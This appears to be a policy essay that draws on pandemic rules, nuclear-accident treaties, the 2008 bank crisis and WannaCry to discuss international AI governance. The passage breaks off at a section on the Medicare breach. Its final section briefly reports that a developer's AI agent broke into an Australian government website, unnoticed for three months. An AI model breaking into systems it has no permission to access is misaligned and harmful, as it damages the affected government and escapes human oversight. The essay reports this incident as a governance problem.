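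AI has no equivalent of aviation's accident statistics. The 737 MAX had crashed about three times per million flights, many times the rate for similar jets, so regulators could see something was wrong before they knew the cause. For AI, governments don't agree on what counts as an incident, and developers don't routinely publish how often people use a model for a given task. Ten reported failures could come from a dangerous product or from a safe one that many people use. Governments therefore can't yet tell from results which country enforces a common standard well.

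If laboratories in Britain, Japan and Kenya ran the same test on the same version of a model, a large gap between their scores would reveal a problem with a laboratory or with the test itself. The laboratories could repeat this comparison every few months, without waiting for anyone to get hurt.

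## What pandemics show about coordination and national discretion

China grounded the 737 MAX while the FAA still said the plane was airworthy, and nobody could overrule either of them. Epidemics raise the same question of national discretion on a far larger scale, because each government has to decide whether to follow common advice or its own judgement while the facts are uncertain. Governments have had binding rules on this since 2007 and have faced several emergencies under them, including an Ebola epidemic that is still going on.

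### How the International Health Regulations work

The International Health Regulations are an agreement among 196 states, run by the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. Members adopted the present version in 2005, after the SARS epidemic. Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States* (2026) notes that the Regulations bind every WHO member that doesn't opt out. Most treaties, by contrast, apply to a state only after its government ratifies them.

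Every state must build "core capacities", meaning the staff, laboratories and procedures to detect an outbreak, assess it and respond. It must also run an office that WHO can reach at any hour. By the first deadline, June 2012, only about a fifth of states said they had built the core capacities. States score themselves each year, and since 2016 they have also been able to invite outside experts to check.

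When health officials learn of an urgent event, they have 48 hours to assess it. Four diseases always require notification: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. For other events, officials use four questions in Annex 2 of the Regulations:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
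4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. This is an escalation threshold, the point at which someone must report an event or pass it to a higher level. Officials don't need to know the cause. If ten people in one city are in intensive care with a pneumonia that no test can identify, the event is serious and unusual, so the government must report it even if nobody knows whether the disease spreads between people. Officials always apply the four questions to Ebola, cholera and several other diseases, but they may not need to report a small cholera outbreak where cholera is common. Some proposed criteria for AI incidents use similar questions.

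WHO can also follow up rumours and press reports. It asks the government concerned to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the danger is serious enough, WHO's director-general declares a "public health emergency of international concern" and issues temporary recommendations with the advice of an expert committee. States don't have to follow the recommendations.

Article 43 of the International Health Regulations lets a state go further than WHO advises. The state's measures must rest on scientific evidence, and must not restrict travel or intrude on people more than reasonable alternatives would. A state that turns travellers away, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours of introducing the measure. WHO can ask the state to reconsider but can't impose a penalty.

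### Ebola in West Africa

When WHO declared the West African Ebola epidemic an emergency on 8 August 2014, it asked the affected countries to screen departing travellers and advised other countries against general travel bans. *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2016) presents usable information on 187 states, gathered in the spring of 2015 by searching government, travel and news websites and writing to embassies when the answer was unclear. Of these states, 43 refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola, and another 15 imposed other substantial restrictions, such as compulsory quarantine. Together, these 58 states (31%) had gone beyond WHO's advice.

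That figure isn't the share that broke the Regulations, because Article 43 allows extra measures that meet its conditions. It may also be lower than the peak, since the epidemic was fading by then and some countries had already relaxed their rules. Wealth made little difference, with ten of 55 high-income countries and eight of 46 low-income ones barring entry. Geography mattered more, as 15 of the 35 countries in WHO's Americas region had entry bans but only one of the 53 in its European region did.

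Some of the measures made little medical sense. Afghanistan, for example, required a certificate showing that a traveller was free of Ebola. But symptoms can take up to 21 days to appear, and a test can miss the virus until the third day of symptoms, so an infected person could have carried a genuine certificate.

Entry bans give some protection to the country that imposes them, but much of the harm they cause falls on people living with the outbreak. *Reduced Risk of Importing Ebola Virus Disease because of Travel Restrictions*, a modelling study, found that the 2014 restrictions made countries less likely to import a case. EPIcx Lab, an epidemic-modelling group, reviewed the evidence on travel measures more broadly and concluded that in most contexts they only delay the spread. Airlines cut flights into Liberia from 27 a week to six, according to *Ebola*, a review of the response, and travel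 restrictions slowed the delivery of medical supplies and experts to the affected countries.

### The first eleven weeks of COVID-19

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan reach WHO; Taiwan introduces a measure for travellers from the city |
| 1–3 January 2020 | WHO asks China to verify the reports; on 3 January China replies that it has 44 cases |
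| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus passes between people |
| 22–23 January | WHO's expert committee can't agree on whether this is an international emergency; China seals off Wuhan |
| 30 January | WHO declares an emergency, with 98 known cases outside China |
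| 11 March | WHO describes the outbreak as a pandemic |
| 18 March | Every WHO member has introduced at least one travel measure |

*The adoption of international travel measures during the first year* (Grépin, Song and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed count of what governments did at their borders, recording 11,431 travel measures in 2020. More than 60% of WHO's members had adopted at least one before WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency. Many of these measures were only health checks on arrival, which don't normally conflict with WHO's advice. But more than two-thirds of the countries that had acted, or roughly 40% of all members, had already gone further.

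WHO then recommended against travel restrictions, but governments imposed many more of them. Before WHO announced a pandemic in March, six members had completely closed their borders by land, sea or air. By the end of the year, about 56% had done so. In the 2009 influenza pandemic and the West African Ebola epidemic, between a quarter and a third of countries took travel measures of any kind.

Few governments explained themselves promptly. On 7 February 2020, WHO knew of 72 states with travel restrictions, but only 23 had officially reported them. Grépin and colleagues had to rely mostly on press reports, partly because many governments never told WHO about their measures and partly because WHO doesn't publish the reports it receives. Article 43 lets states exceed WHO's advice if they give reasons, but in practice most exceeded it without giving any and faced no obvious consequences.

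### The lost month

WHO's members asked for an independent review, and the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response published its main report in May 2021. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, chaired the Panel. It concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days before it did. It also thought WHO should have warned earlier that the virus was probably spreading between people, instead of waiting for proof.

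The Panel criticized what followed more harshly, calling February 2020 a lost month. WHO had given its strongest available warning, but most governments waited to see what would happen, and few used the time to build up testing, trace contacts or stock hospitals with protective equipment. The pandemic announcement came 41 days after the emergency declaration, so governments wasted considerably more time than WHO's committee had.

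Many governments did restrict travel in those weeks, going further than WHO advised, but they did less at home than it recommended. Politicians may have preferred border measures because these are quick and visible and mostly inconvenience foreigners.

### How well preparedness scores predicted results

The 2019 Global Health Security Index tried to measure how well 195 countries could cope with a pandemic by scoring their laboratories, surveillance, health systems and similar capacities. The United States ranked first, Britain second, New Zealand 35th and Vietnam 50th. By the end of 2020, the United States and Britain each had a COVID-19 death rate many times that of New Zealand or Vietnam.

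The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022, *The Lancet*) examined 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusting for differences such as the age of the population. Neither the index nor the scores from WHO's outside evaluations were meaningfully associated with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. But countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections.

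Critics of such findings blame the death figures, because poor countries with few laboratories miss many COVID-19 deaths, which makes low-scoring countries look more successful than they were. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) instead used excess deaths, the number of deaths above what would normally be expected, and adjusted for age. They found that countries with higher index scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, with the United States a conspicuous exception. Jennifer Nuzzo, a co-author, had helped create the index and so had an interest in the result, but excess deaths are clearly the better measure when countries test so unequally.

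Both results may be partly right. Laboratories and trained staff save lives if a government uses them, and the index couldn't measure whether it would. Similarly, international rules that require governments to have certain capacities don't ensure that governments will use them.

### Was central authority too weak?

Chatham House, a London think tank, describes the global response to COVID-19 as improvised. It argues that the WHO had no enforcement powers and that governments had already weakened it. On this reading, the world needed an organisation strong enough to get the facts early and make states act on them.

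In the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO depended on China for information about Wuhan and could not send investigators without its permission. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus more than a week before anyone published the sequence. The team that published it did so without official approval, and the authorities closed its laboratory the next day for "rectification".

Vaccine distribution is further evidence for a stronger centre. Rich countries bought far more doses than they needed, while fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021. No country acting alone had much reason to correct this.

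February 2020 is weaker evidence for an international power to command governments than it first appears. Governments already had WHO's warning and its advice on testing and tracing. Such a power would have helped only if they had obeyed, and even EU states did not reliably meet their obligations under the AI Act.

### Or did national variation help?

On the opposite reading, it was fortunate that nobody could impose one policy, because WHO's advice was sometimes wrong. Until June 2020, WHO did not recommend that the general public wear masks where the virus was spreading, though people in much of East Asia had started months earlier. It also recommended against travel restrictions, which New Zealand, Australia, Taiwan and Vietnam all used to keep the virus out. New Zealand, a country of five million people, had recorded fewer than 30 deaths by the middle of 2021. If WHO's advice had been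 binding, these countries could not have restricted travel as they did.

WHO softened its position in late February 2020, accepting that restrictions might be justified at the start of an outbreak to gain time to prepare, for example in places with few international connections. Grépin and colleagues report that later reviews support some measures, particularly quarantine combined with testing, if a country adopts them early and applies them to all travellers. Most countries neither adopted measures early nor applied them to all travellers.

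Variation also let governments fit their measures to local conditions, although many failed to. Peru imposed one of Latin America's earliest and strictest lockdowns and still had one of the highest death rates in the world. Most Peruvian workers had informal jobs and couldn't afford to stay at home, and many families had no refrigerator and had to shop often at crowded markets. Sweden relied mainly on voluntary measures. It had far more deaths in 2020 than Norway or Finland, but some estimates of excess deaths for 2020 to 2022 put it among the lowest in Europe, so how well it did compared with other countries depends on the period measured.

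These comparisons have limits. New Zealand is a remote group of islands, and it needed a closed border because other countries had failed to control the virus. Some of the variation also reflected money more than judgement, since closing a border requires much less equipment than testing the people who cross it. Almost 80% of low-income countries closed their borders completely in 2020, against about 40% of high-income ones, and it took until September for nearly all low-income countries to test travellers in any form.

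Governments were also slow to learn from one another. In February 2020 they could see what was happening in Wuhan, and later in northern Italy, but most still waited to act. Learning was much faster where researchers had measured results in a common way. In June 2020 a large British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen, and doctors in many countries were soon using it. Nobody had comparable evidence on the effects of border restrictions. Governments and journalists used "border closure" for rules that left a border partly open, and most countries never officially told WHO when a measure had ended.

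### Sharing information and choosing measures

Treating information and control measures separately resolves much of the disagreement between these two readings. Common rules on information had large benefits and restricted governments little. Two days after the genetic sequence appeared, WHO published a German team's protocol for a laboratory test, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine. Any country could use the sequence, whatever it thought about lockdowns. The information failures came from too little sharing, and nobody has argued convincingly that countries would have done better with differing case definitions or slower reports.

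The effects of pandemic control measures depended on geography, household incomes, trust and hospital capacity, so a single instruction for New Zealand, Peru and Sweden would have suited at most one of them. This is a reason to give countries discretion over measures within their borders. Travel bans are harder to classify, because each country chooses its own but the harm falls largely on foreigners.

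Travel bans can also discourage the reporting that other countries rely on. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa and Botswana identified the Omicron variant and quickly reported it. Within days, Britain, the EU and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in samples taken before the restrictions began. A health minister who saw this could reasonably conclude that it is better to report a little later. The fourth question in Annex 2 makes the problem worse, because the prospect of travel restrictions adds to a government's duty to report while giving it a strong reason not to.

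### The 2024 amendments

WHO's members amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025 for states that had not rejected them. WHO can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert than the existing emergency declaration. Each state must name an authority to coordinate how its government carries out the Regulations, and a new committee oversees how states carry them out. Grépin and colleagues also mention a stronger procedure for disputes over travel and trade restrictions.

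The basic bargain has not changed. The text published by the Council of the EU keeps the four-question instrument and the 24-hour limit. WHO still can't send investigators into a country without permission, although the Independent Panel wanted it to have that power. States can still exceed WHO's recommendations without penalty.

Even so, some governments thought the amendments went too far. The United States rejected them in July 2025, calling them a threat to its sovereignty, and Italy, Israel and others did too. The United States left WHO in early 2026, as HealthDay's *Ebola Outbreaks in Africa Trigger Global Health Emergency, U.S. Travel Warnings* (2026) reported.

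### Ebola again in 2026

On 17 May 2026 WHO declared an emergency over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The virus is a rare type of Ebola with no licensed vaccine or treatment. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, made the declaration two days before the expert committee met, which the Regulations allow when the affected countries agree. He judged that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. The procedure was much quicker than in January 2020.

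The advice that followed also took more account of local conditions. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives separate recommendations to the two affected countries (Congo and Uganda), their neighbours and all other countries. The affected countries were to screen departing travellers, and their neighbours were to get laboratories and response teams ready. Other countries were mainly to inform travellers and prepare to treat a case. WHO recommended that neither the neighbours nor the other countries suspend flights or refuse entry, and it asked every state to report any travel measure it took.

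A US order had already taken effect on 18 May, barring certain foreigners who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan during the previous 21 days, according to CDC's *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States*. But WHO's recommendations four days later listed only Congo and Uganda as having detected the virus. Canada stopped approving visas for Congolese citizens and required anyone arriving from the three countries to isolate for 21 days. By early June more than a dozen countries had restrictions, EuroZprávy.cz reported in *Země kvůli ebole zavádí zákazy cestování. WHO je silně proti*.

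WHO asked governments to lift the blanket restrictions, saying that they were disrupting supply chains and had "no basis in science" (The Canadian Press, *WHO calls for travel restrictions on Ebola-affected countries to be lifted*, 2026). That phrase goes too far, given the evidence that bans can delay the arrival of a disease. The US CDC also reasonably argues that exposed people may travel before they have symptoms, when the temperature checks that WHO prefers would miss them. But isolating or monitoring arrivals for 21 days addresses the same problem while still letting doctors and aid workers travel. Canada, the United States and Mexico had themselves described the risk in their countries as low. Völkerrechtsblog's *Ebola and International Health Regulations* criticises such restrictions as disproportionate and discriminatory, and notes that Canada explicitly linked its measures to the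 football World Cup.

Uganda had 15 confirmed Ebola cases in early June. On a visit to Kampala, Tedros said that the country was reporting openly and that continued restrictions would mainly damage its economy, according to allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026). Canada answered WHO's appeal by saying that the safety of Canadians came first.

By 17 November, WHO (2026) had received reports of more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. Nobody can tell from these totals how much harm the travel bans did, because the worst-affected parts of Congo were already in a humanitarian crisis and health workers there needed secure routes to reach patients.

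### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

The other reform is a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025. It covers prevention, health workers, research and the supply of medical products. It expressly denies WHO any power to order lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans, so governments have chosen to leave control measures to national discretion. Chatham House complains that the agreement's commitments on fair access to vaccines and on long-term funding are non-binding or missing.

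Countries can't sign the agreement until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, and 60 countries must then ratify it before it takes effect. Under the annex's system, a country that finds a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation.

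In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Sharing resumed, and in 2011 WHO's members agreed on a system for influenza that gives poorer countries something in exchange. The annex would extend the same principle to other pathogens.

Negotiators were supposed to finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS) by May 2026 but needed more time, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Poorer countries object that they could then never prove which company had used their data, and so could not claim vaccines in return. In September,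 negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases should take part, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). They met again in November and now aim to finish the annex for the May 2027 World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

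## What nuclear accidents, the 2008 financial crisis and WannaCry show

Almost seven years after the first reports of COVID-19, governments still haven't finished the Pandemic Agreement. They wrote and adopted two treaties within five months of the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The financial crisis of 2008 led to expensive new rules for banks in most large economies. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 led to hardly any international rules, and specialists had stopped most of its spread within a day. Some people who want binding AI rules think a crisis may finally bring governments to agree, so it matters why the responses to these crises differed.

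### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

Before the accident, most governments had only voluntary guidance on warning one another. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) advised neighbouring countries to report any release of radioactive material that might cross a border and affect safety there. It also advised them to keep contacts available at all hours and test the lines between them often. Experts or observers from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union, took part in the drafting, but no country had to follow the advice. A few countries had gone further. Four Nordic countries made an agreement with the IAEA in 1963 on help after radiation accidents, and there were several two-country agreements in Europe from 1977 onwards (Watanabe, *Multilateral conventions*).

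The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. The next day Soviet authorities evacuated nearly 50,000 people from Pripyat, the closest town, but told no other government. Sweden and Finland reported unusual radiation on 28 April. According to Salo's *Information exchange after Chernobyl*, rumours at first blamed Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant. But the weather pointed to the Soviet Union, and the mix of radioactive substances pointed to a reactor rather than a bomb. The Soviet Union confirmed the accident that evening.

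Salo, who headed the IAEA's radiation protection section, explains that the agency had no mandate to ask countries for their measurements. Many sent them anyway. The Soviet Union agreed to supply daily readings from seven stations and began doing so on 9 May, almost two weeks after the Chernobyl explosion.

Each country still decided for itself how to protect the public. Existing international guidance dealt with the area around a damaged plant and gave little help to a government whose whole population faced a moderate rise in radiation. Limits on contaminated food varied widely, even within West Germany. Federal advice set the limit for iodine in milk at 500 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per litre, while the state of Hesse set it at 20.

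The IAEA's governing board decided on 21 May to have experts draft two treaties. Experts from 62 countries drafted them between 21 July and 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Governments adopted both treaties on 26 September, and 50 countries signed that day. The treaty on early warning took effect a month later, because only three states had to accept it first.

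Its text appears in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It sets out three main steps:

1. The country with the accident must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and every country that may be affected what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where.
2. It must promptly add what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather, radiation measurements and protective measures, and keep this information up to date.
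3. The IAEA must pass the warning on to its members and to other countries that may be affected.

The treaty doesn't define "forthwith" in hours, whereas the health regulations give governments 24 hours to report a serious outbreak. The duty to notify applies only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country. The country with the accident has to make that judgement first.

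Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet investigation, said officials delayed because they didn't understand the scale of the accident or realise that contamination would leave the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). If that was true, the new treaty might not have made them report it any sooner. The Netherlands suggested a simpler threshold, under which countries would voluntarily report any accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant. The evacuation of Pripyat would have met it a day before Sweden and Finland announced their readings. The conference referred this and other stronger proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion, and the treaty's threshold is still the one adopted in 1986.

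The second treaty covers emergency help. Countries don't have to send help, but they must tell the IAEA in advance what experts and equipment they could offer. The treaty also protects foreign helpers from arrest and lawsuits, and the country that asked for help must pay for any that isn't offered free.

Governments could move this fast because they were committing to little and already had much of the text. The threshold in the early-warning treaty closely follows the 1985 guidelines. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation" when asked what difference the treaty would have made in April.

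### Peer review and Fukushima

Governments took eight more years to agree on a treaty on nuclear plant safety. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires each country to meet its obligations through its own law and to report on what it has done. National regulators still decide which plants get a licence. The American regulator, the NRC, lists four duties under the convention: submit a national report, review other countries' reports, answer their questions and attend the meetings.

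In 2010 Japan told the other members that it had "ensured implementation" of the convention (Hibbs, 2015, *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*). On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose owner had prepared for one of less than six metres, and three reactors melted down. Hibbs concludes that Japan had not met the convention's requirements to choose safe sites and keep the regulator independent. Any reviewer could have seen that the regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, but the other members had no means of forcing Japan to change this.

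The duty to warn worked better. Japan told the IAEA about the emergency on the day it began. Its neighbours still complained, particularly in April, when the plant's owner released about 10,000 tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea and South Korea said it had received no warning.

After the accident, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and inspections compulsory. China, India and the United States refused to give up that much sovereignty. Switzerland tried again in 2013 with an amendment that would have set safety targets for old reactors as well as new ones. Hibbs explains that European governments had for years made owners upgrade their plants, while the United States had relied on cheaper measures and might have had to close many older units under the amendment. Reactor manufacturers also lobbied their governments, because a target could favour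 one company's design over another's. By 2015 Russia opposed the amendment too, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. Members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

At the latest peer review meeting, in April 2026, 87 of the 98 members took part and 13 had sent no report, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026). None of those 13 operates a nuclear power plant, which makes the missing reports less serious. It is more worrying that Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, left written questions unanswered. Only 12 countries had published their reports on the IAEA's website by the time of the meeting, so outsiders could add little pressure.

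### Central banks and bank guarantees in 2008

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and banks around the world largely stopped lending to one another. European banks urgently needed dollars because they had bought American assets with short-term dollar loans. The European Central Bank (ECB) can create euros but not dollars.

The US Federal Reserve helped through swap lines. If one euro buys $1.40, the ECB gives the Fed €5 billion and receives $7 billion, and both agree to reverse the exchange at the same rate on a fixed date. The ECB lends the dollars to European banks and pays the Fed interest. If a European bank fails, the ECB bears the loss, so the Fed has to trust only the ECB instead of assessing hundreds of commercial banks.

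The Fed could do this within days because it didn't need a vote in Congress and little of what it did was new. Central bank governors already met regularly in Basel. The Fed had opened temporary swap lines after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and reopened lines with the ECB and the Swiss central bank in December 2007.

Governments had no similar arrangement for guaranteeing bank deposits. On 30 September Ireland announced that it would guarantee nearly all the debts of six banks, a promise worth more than twice the country's yearly output. It hadn't consulted Britain, where Irish banks competed for savings. A guarantee calms savers at home but gives savers in other countries a reason to move their money there, so neighbouring governments come under pressure to match it.

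| Date in 2008 | Central banks | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September | The Fed opens swap lines with Japan, Britain and Canada, raising the total limit to $247 billion | |
| 29–30 September | The Fed raises the limit to $620 billion | Ireland guarantees its banks |
| 4–5 October | | France, Germany, Britain and Italy promise to coordinate; a day later Germany promises to protect all private savings |
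| 8 October | Six central banks cut interest rates together | Britain announces a plan to put public money into its banks |
| 12–13 October | The Fed removes the limits for the ECB, Britain and Switzerland | Euro-area governments agree on a common approach to guarantees and rescues |

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), says that central banks and finance ministries coordinated the guarantees. That is a fair description of events after 12 October 2008, but in the two weeks before, European governments were mostly reacting to one another. They then agreed to raise the minimum protection in every EU country from €20,000 per saver to €50,000, and later to €100,000. Ireland eventually put about €64 billion into its banks and needed an international rescue loan in 2010.

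Cooperation among central banks had its own weakness, because the Fed chose whom to help. By the end of October 2008 it had swap lines with 14 central banks, including those of Denmark, Norway and Sweden. Iceland, whose three largest banks had just collapsed, didn't get one. The borrowers repaid everything, and in 2013 the Fed and five other central banks made their lines permanent.

The lasting rules came through the G20. Its finance ministers had met since 1999, but its leaders met for the first time in Washington in November 2008. In April 2009 they turned an existing group, the Financial Stability Forum, into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), with more members and a wider mandate. The FSB can't bind anyone, but it recommends standards, reviews whether members have adopted them and publishes the results. Every year it also lists the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide.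 National regulators require those banks to hold extra capital, in an amount that depends on each bank's score for potential damage. The Basel III rules came out of the same effort. Wilkinson and colleagues note that poorer countries had little say in any of this, although the crisis had hurt them too.

### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand money to unlock them. It could also spread by itself from one Windows computer to another. It appeared on 12 May 2017 and infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service, which had to cancel appointments and operations. Some trusts shut down their own systems because central advice hadn't reached them in time.

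The means to prevent the attack already existed. Microsoft had published a fix in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Most rich countries also had a computer emergency response team, a group of specialists who deal with attacks and exchange information with similar teams abroad. These teams have had a worldwide association since 1990. Britain had opened its National Cyber Security Centre only seven months before the attack.

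Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British researcher, noticed that WannaCry tried to contact a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address for about $10 so that he could count the infections. WannaCry contained an instruction to stop if it could reach the address, so his purchase halted most of the spread that day. Hutchins hadn't known this would happen, and other researchers had to confirm it. Computers whose files WannaCry had already encrypted stayed locked. Over the next few days, researchers found versions that used other addresses and registered those too, while Microsoft released fixes for versions of Windows it no longer supported.

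Experts could work together this quickly partly because the information was easy to share and check. A web address or a copy of the malicious program reveals little about the person who passes it on, and a stranger can test it within minutes. The experts also didn't need a minister's approval. Wilkinson and colleagues think this informality helped, and that seems right, but the attack also contained an off switch that a more careful criminal would have left out. In June another attack, NotPetya, exploited the same weakness in Windows, had no off switch and did about $10 billion of damage. The experts had explained six weeks earlier how to fix the weakness, but they couldn't make anyone install the fix.

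Diplomacy was much slower. Britain's security minister publicly blamed North Korea in October, five months after the attack, and the American and British governments did not do so formally until December. A UN group of government experts on how states should behave in cyberspace ended its talks in June without an agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the attack helped clarify that targets such as hospitals are off limits, but they acknowledge that the relevant UN norms date from 2015. The main reforms were domestic, such as Britain's decision to centralise its response to cyberattacks.

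The paper attributes the lack of international rules to the absence of any institution with authority over the problem. Governments' own interests probably mattered as much, because the governments that would have had to write strict rules also collected hacking tools. WannaCry relied on one that the US National Security Agency had developed and failed to keep secret.

### Do crises produce rules?

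Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding international AI rules are nearly impossible at present. The United States and China both put national advantage first, other countries want access to the technology, and private companies hold most of the information. A serious AI crisis could change this by making delay worse for countries than agreement. Without wishing for a crisis, they advise preparing for one by drafting treaties in advance, giving government AI institutes a formal role in emergencies, agreeing on what would trigger action, and opening private channels between rival governments.

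The advice to prepare has the best support. Negotiators in 1986 started from the 1985 guidelines, the Fed expanded swap lines it already had, and the G20 built the FSB out of an older body. Wilkinson and colleagues add the 2016 agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which had been fully drafted for years before enough governments were ready to accept it. The Dutch proposal also supports them, because it was stronger but was left out of the first text and never added later.

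But existing institutions aren't enough by themselves. WHO had binding regulations before COVID-19, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety had been in force for more than 14 years when the tsunami reached Fukushima.

The paper's explanation of which crises lead to rules is weaker. It credits the success of the 2008 response to four conditions: the harm fell on all the major economies, institutions already existed, the cause was clear, and a few people had the authority to act. Three main cases are too few to show which of these conditions were necessary. Chernobyl, which the paper also counts as a success, doesn't fit the shared-harm condition. The fallout badly hurt the Soviet Union and parts of Europe. The United States was hardly affected, yet it signed both treaties on the first day.

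Cost explains the nuclear cases better. Governments agreed within months to tell neighbours about accidents, which is cheap, but even after Fukushima they refused to bind themselves to rebuilding old reactors, which is expensive. The new bank rules of 2008 were also expensive, but by then the United States and Europe had already paid for rescues at home, and each wanted the other's banks to face similar limits.

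The choice of cases is a larger problem. Researchers who study only crises can't find out whether rules also come about without them, and those who study only famous treaties will miss the disasters that led to no treaty.

| | Lasting international rules | Few or none |
|---|---|---|
| After a crisis | Chernobyl; the 2008 financial crisis | Three Mile Island; Bhopal; Fukushima; WannaCry |
| Without a comparable crisis | The Nordic agreement of 1963; the nuclear liability treaties of 1960 and 1963; the Biological Weapons Convention | Most proposals for new treaties |

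The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island changed American nuclear regulation but produced no treaty. The gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984. An international convention on industrial accidents followed nine years later, and only about 20 countries have ratified it. Wilkinson and colleagues describe COVID-19 and climate change as crises that haven't produced adequate rules, but they say much less about rules that governments made without a crisis. The EU's AI Act, for example, binds 27 countries, and no AI disaster came before it.

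Crises can therefore speed up an agreement, especially one that requires little of governments or is already drafted, but the record doesn't show that governments have to wait for a crisis. Waiting would also be risky because nobody knows how large the first disaster would be. Governments survived Chernobyl and the 2008 crisis and could write rules afterwards, but the people most worried about advanced AI fear accidents that would leave much less room for correction.

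### The limits of the nuclear comparison

Writers on AI governance draw on nuclear history more than on finance or cybersecurity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make nuclear comparisons. Some use the early history of the atomic bomb, others deterrence between rival powers, international bodies such as the IAEA, or the safety rules for power plants. These subjects are very different, so a claim that AI is "like nuclear" means little unless the writer specifies which one.

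AI differs considerably from nuclear technology. Software is harder to inspect than uranium, and private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. After Hiroshima everyone could see what an atomic bomb did, but experts and governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some of the works reviewed propose controlling specialised chips in the way that treaties control nuclear material. This comparison is also imperfect, since chips aren't radioactive and a finished model can be copied without them.

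Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies ready-made concepts, makes bold proposals easier to discuss and shows what may fail. The Baruch Plan is the best example of such a failure. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way of preserving the American lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. The Baruch Plan's failure is also evidence against relying on crises to produce agreement. The destruction of two cities had made governments consider proposals that would normally have seemed absurd, but they still didn't agree.

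Hatz's defence is sensible, but the review's choice of works favours it. The review left out studies that made no recommendations for AI or didn't examine a nuclear case closely enough, so writers who saw little to learn from nuclear cases were less likely to be included. Hatz also passes on warnings from some of the works. The world has gone through the nuclear age only once, so nobody can test whether a different plan would have succeeded in the 1940s.

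Nuclear accident reporting is a closer match for AI than weapons control, because countries can warn each other without giving up any technology. But Sweden and Finland detected Chernobyl's fallout with their own instruments, without needing the Soviet Union to tell them. An AI failure produces no fallout that other countries can measure, so their governments depend much more on the developer or its supervising authority to report it.

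## How governments handle AI incidents that cross borders

In September 2026, Australia learned from OpenAI that one of the company's agents had broken into a government website three months earlier. No Australian official had noticed, which shows how far a government can depend on a developer for news of an AI failure.

### The Medicare breach

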